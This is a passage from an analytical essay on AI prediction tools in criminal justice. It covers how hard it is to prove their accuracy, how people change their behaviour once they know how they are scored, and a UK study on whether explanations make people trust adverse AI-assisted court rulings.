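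The difficulty is proving the accuracy. If a system makes no mistakes in n tests, its developer can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below e when

(1 − e)^n ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a machine's error rate is below 5 percent takes 59 tests without a mistake, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Developers can run thousands of such tests for faces or fingerprints, but nobody has 3,000 drivers whose state of knowledge is beyond dispute.

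Near-perfect forecasts raise a different objection, that the person has not done anything yet. But such accuracy could also justify a milder response. If police know that a man will attack his neighbour on Friday evening, they can stand outside the neighbour's door and send him home. Locking him up for years would need a justification other than preventing that attack.

### When people know how they are scored

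In Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report", a police chief learns that his department has predicted he will commit murder, and this changes what he intends to do. Real defendants can also respond to a forecast, or to the facts it is based on.

The records in Daniel's case show how this can make a calibrated score inaccurate. Police rearrested 30 percent of the 200 men who worked and finished treatment in prison, and 67.5 percent of the other 800. Suppose prisoners learn that the board favours treatment, and 200 of the others enrol to impress it. If the programme has no effect, 135 of them will be rearrested. The rate among men who finished treatment will rise to 195 out of 400, or 49 percent, while the tool still predicts 30 percent. If the programme reduces rearrests, the rate will rise less.

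Some responses to a prediction tool only hide the evidence. Suppose that 60 percent of drivers who know about the drugs carry two phones, and 5 percent of the rest do, so a second phone has a likelihood ratio of 12. If half of the smugglers with two phones learn this and leave one at home, the ratio drops to 6. Innocent travellers may also start leaving a phone at home to avoid suspicion. If the share of them with two phones falls from 5 to 2 percent, the ratio rises to 15, and the tool looks better than it did at first only because innocent people have changed their habits.

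Messages are even easier to adapt. Once people expect a model to read their conversations, anyone with something to hide can plant an innocent message, as prosecutors said Rinderknecht did.

Keeping the formula secret would make these responses harder, but it would also stop the defence from testing the system and people from knowing which conduct to avoid. A better compromise is to publish the factors, favour those that people can change only by behaving better, for example by attending hearings, and recheck calibration afterwards.

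### Do explanations make a bad result acceptable?

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (ResponseSource, 2026) gives the results on seven-point scales.

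| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. Even with an explanation, participants leaned towards appealing, and their emotional trust stayed below the middle of the scale. They were imagining a loss, so people who actually lose their liberty may react differently. Everyone imagined an AI-assisted ruling, so the experiment does not show whether they would have had more trust in a judge working alone.

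A court might welcome explanations that lead to fewer appeals, but they could do harm if they discourage appeals of correct and mistaken rulings equally. Suppose that judges detain 1,000 people because of a 95 percent score, and a polite explanation persuades some of the 50 who would have stayed out of trouble not to appeal. Those people lose one of their few chances to have the mistake corrected. Brennan-Marquez, by contrast, wants explanations so that a judge can reject a claim when its explanation fails. An experiment that bears on his standard would give people correct and incorrect rulings and measure whether explanations help them tell which ones to challenge.
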